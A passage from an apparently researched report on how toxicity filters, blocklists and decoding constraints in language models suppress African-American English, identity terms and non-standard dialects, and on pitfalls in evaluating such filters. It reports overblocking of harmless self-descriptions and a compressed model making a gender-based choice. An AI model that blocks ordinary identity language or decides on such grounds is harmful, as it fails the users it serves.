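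The clearest evidence of the opposite error comes from two 2021 studies. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (not the Xu of the BlenderBot study) applied four methods to GPT-2 medium. They measured how improbable three sets of harmless tweets were under each modified model: tweets in African-American English, the same tweets rewritten in white-aligned English, and 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The first two sets have the same content, so a difference between them mostly reflects dialect.

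Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They measured loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in both dialects. Only some of the methods in the two studies act during decoding.

| Method | Study | Where it acts | Effect on text by or about minorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
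| Further training on non-toxic text | Xu | Weights | Poorer continuations of African-American English |
| PPLM | Xu | Decoding | Perplexity 4.3 times as high on identity mentions, 2.1 times on white-aligned tweets |
| GeDi | Xu | Decoding | Perplexity on African-American English, relative to white-aligned English, rises from about 3 to almost 400 times |
| Best of 10 by a toxicity classifier | Xu | Decoding, by reranking | Poorer continuations of African-American English |
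| Removing toxic training documents | Welbl | Weights | Loss rises more for women than men, most for Hispanic Americans among ethnic groups, and more for African-American English |
| Best of 4 by a toxicity classifier | Welbl | Decoding, by reranking | Loss rises by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group |

The figure of almost 400 comes from strong steering, though it was still far weaker than GeDi's default, at which perplexity was nearly infinite. PPLM and GeDi also change every next-token probability, so these figures may not apply to a short blocklist.

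Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare continuations from all four methods with continuations from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality fell more after prompts in African-American English. For example, raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after those prompts as after white-aligned ones. Raters who don't know the dialect may be poor judges of its fluency, but they should find it easier to judge whether a text stays on topic.

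All four methods learn from the same kind of labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mark it as toxic, and words such as "gay" are common in abuse, so classifiers learn to associate both with toxicity. A decoder that uses such a classifier is then less likely to write in the dialect or mention the people targeted by the abuse.

### How a small loss can hide a large bias

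The last row of the table looks reassuring, but Welbl and colleagues prove that it shouldn't reassure anyone. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss of a text of n tokens by more than

−(ln ε) / n per token

Perplexity can stay almost the same even when a filter removes most texts about a group. If a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can make a text at most 1/ε times less likely, and the loss averages that penalty over all the tokens. Suppose a filter accepts each text about Muslims with probability 1 percent and accepts all other texts. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, and perplexity by at most about 5 percent. But if 10 percent of the model's texts were about Muslims before filtering, only about 0.1 percent are afterwards. An audit therefore has to count how often the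 filter rejects harmless text about each group.

Strong filtering also makes the classifier's remaining flags less reliable. For example, a classifier might flag 80 percent of toxic texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 20 percent of the model's texts are toxic, about 9 percent of the flagged texts are harmless. If a constraint cuts the toxic share to 1 percent, about 71 percent of the texts that the same classifier flags are harmless.

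Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2 percent of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept strengthening the constraint to eliminate these false positives would mostly be removing mentions of gay people from the output.

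The human ratings also cast doubt on an apparent difference between dialects. By Perspective API's scores, the unmodified model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after prompts in African-American English and 0.59 after white-aligned prompts. But human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity scores of 0.11 and 0.10. A sample of 100 per set is too small to rule out a slight difference, but Perspective API seems to have exaggerated it.

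### Blocking how people describe themselves

A blocklist can cause the same harm without a classifier. Suppose a woman asks for a short profile that mentions that she is a lesbian and has a wife and two children. After "Dana is a proud", the model gives "lesbian" a probability of 0.80, "working" 0.10, "single" 0.06 and all other words 0.04. Blocking "lesbian" raises "working" to 0.50, "single" to 0.30 and the other words to 0.20. Three profiles in ten would then describe a married woman as single.

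Some public lists are even broader. For *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) started from a list hosted at Carnegie Mellon University, which was also the source of one of BlenderBot's lists. They had to edit it so that it wouldn't remove mentions of identities such as "asian" and "canadian." A chatbot that blocked the words on the unedited list couldn't write "I moved here from Seoul and joined an Asian book club."

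Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no social identity, so it can't safely use such words even if members of a group can. That argument makes more sense when a chatbot is replying in its own voice than when it is helping a user write a poem or a memoir, because the words will then be the user's. Welbl and colleagues accept that their approach would be wrong for some applications. A developer could at least let the model repeat words that users have applied to themselves, though a bully could exploit that by pretending to belong to the group.

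### Better classifiers, rules and lists

Xu and colleagues recommend better labels as one remedy. Annotators can make fewer mistakes if the instructions tell them which dialect a text is in, or if they speak it themselves, but such labels cost more. Training methods that try to ignore misleading patterns in the old labels were still far from perfect in 2021. A program could also set a separate toxicity threshold for each dialect, but it would have to guess the user's dialect, which many people would object to as racial profiling.

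Rules that take account of context can reduce errors, but they don't remove them. To filter training data, Ngo and colleagues wrote statements typical of the rhetoric they wanted to exclude and used a language model to calculate how likely each statement was to follow a given document. A high probability suggests that the document has similar views, whatever words it uses. People judged 9.4 percent of the documents flagged for removal harmful, compared with 0.7 percent of those kept. But 83 percent of the flagged documents were harmless, and another 5.9 percent explained or opposed hateful views. A reranker could apply the same test to finished replies, with the same risk of rejecting criticism of racism.

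People from the affected groups could also help write the lists. They are more likely to know which words are insults, which are ordinary self-descriptions, and which can be either, depending on the speaker. They won't always agree, so a list for a public chatbot may need exceptions or a setting that users can change.

The audit by Alexander and colleagues shows that the choice of reviewers matters. They asked 500 American adults which of two disparities more deserved investigation. Two participants given the same pair agreed only 52.9 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Some accepted a disparity because it fitted a stereotype they held. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren at a stranger's approach, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful and another found it realistic. Participants gave the lowest priority to cases about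 gender identity, even when every non-binary character had made the same choice. A majority vote could therefore leave out the harms that matter most to a small group.

### Languages and groups with little coverage

Most of the tools in these experiments are for English. Welbl and colleagues noted that in 2021 Perspective API had toxicity classifiers for English and six other languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages. Translating a blocklist is easier than training a classifier, but a translated list misses local insults and can ban harmless words spelled the same as offensive ones.

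Spoken varieties without a standard spelling are harder still. Straattaal, a way of speaking among young people in Dutch cities, mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and languages spoken by Moroccan families. "Doekoe", for example, comes from the Sranan word for money. A list would need every common spelling of each word, and the training data of a classifier trained on standard Dutch would contain few of them. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that quality filters disproportionately remove non-standard varieties from training data, which worsens the shortage.

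Oldenhof and colleagues found that language models consistently associated Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds, and that the association was stronger in larger and newer models. Dutch participants made the same association, which has a factual basis in the variety's history. The association becomes harmful if a model then treats the writer differently. Earlier work they cite found that stereotypes about speakers of German dialects affected simulated hiring decisions. A decoder that masks names and identity words would not remove this signal, because features of the dialect appear throughout the text.

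Coverage is also uneven across social groups. BiasFilter's training data left out disability and class, and CAFIE's lists left out non-binary people. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones, in both English and Spanish. Testing a method only on men and women does not show whether it reduces this bias.

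### When the filter also grades the result

Many of the studies in earlier sections evaluated a method with the same model that had steered it, which can make the method look more effective than it is. Suppose 20 percent of a model's replies are toxic, and a classifier misses a quarter of these but never flags a harmless reply, so it flags 15 percent of all replies. A program then keeps generating until it gets a reply that the classifier accepts. Measured with the classifier, toxicity falls from 15 percent to zero. The actual rate falls from 20 percent to 5.9 percent, because 5 of every 85 accepted replies are toxic.

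A second classifier helps measure the toxicity left after filtering only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also misses a quarter of toxic replies, but independently of the first, it labels 4.4 percent of the remaining replies toxic, which is close to the true rate. If it misses exactly the same replies, it finds none. Welbl and colleagues filtered with one classifier and graded with Perspective API to avoid grading the filter with itself. But both were trained on people's ratings of online comments, so they could still share a bias against certain words, which made the study's human evaluation important.

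Language models used as graders can apply different standards of fairness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automatic test of whether models treat opposing political views with equal depth and quality. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that a Claude model had graded. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. A constraint that produced polite evasions could therefore score well with one grader and badly with the other.

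Guidetti and Ryan (2026) concluded in *From Minds to Models* that sentiment scores also can't separate prejudice from the tone of the history that a question brings up. They compared the sentiment of three older GPT models' answers to the same 14 questions about eight racial categories, plus a version that didn't mention race. An accurate paragraph about slavery contains many negative words, so a decoder might raise its sentiment score by leaving slavery out.

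### Settings that change which group looks favoured

Even without a constraint, ordinary decoding settings can reverse the result of a fairness test. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generated 100 texts per prompt from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo at many settings and measured the share of texts with negative sentiment or negative regard for each group. With nucleus sampling from GPT-2, the apparently favoured group changed from Christians to Muslims at a threshold p of about 0.65. With top-k sampling from GPT-Neo, the order of Black and white people reversed at a k of about 250.

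More varied text was also more negative. GPT-2's share of texts with negative regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 percent depending on k alone. But the gaps between groups tended to shrink. As the temperature rose, negative regard went from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for men. The gap fell from 11.0 points to 4.8 only because negative regard rose for both groups and rose more for women, so reporting the gap alone would make the more negative text look like an improvement.

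These settings could easily distort a test of a constraint. If researchers tested the unconstrained model at the highest of these temperatures and the constrained model at the lowest, negative regard for women would fall by 44 percent even if the constraint had no effect.

Compressing a model can also affect its biases. Kirsten and colleagues saved memory by storing models' weights with less numerical precision. One such method made Mistral agree with stereotypes much more often but did not have this effect on two Llama models. In one example, the original Mistral declined to use gender to decide whether a man, a woman or a non-binary person should get a backstage pass, while the compressed version picked the non-binary person.

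A fair comparison would use the same weights, precision, prompts, reasoning setting, sampling rule and temperature. It would also generate the same number of texts at the same length and score them all with one version of a grader that was not used in the steering. Researchers should repeat the test at several settings, because a constraint that helps at one temperature may fail at another. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes a similar case for testing systems under different design decisions and inputs, since nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model.

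The results should include the rate for each group, the gap between groups, and the share of harmless text by or about each group that the constraint blocks. Readers can then compare constraints at the same level of overblocking. Suppose one constraint removes 60 percent of insults and blocks 1 percent of harmless sentences in African-American English, while another removes 70 percent and blocks 15 percent. The first is probably the better choice for a public chatbot, even though the second has a better toxicity score.
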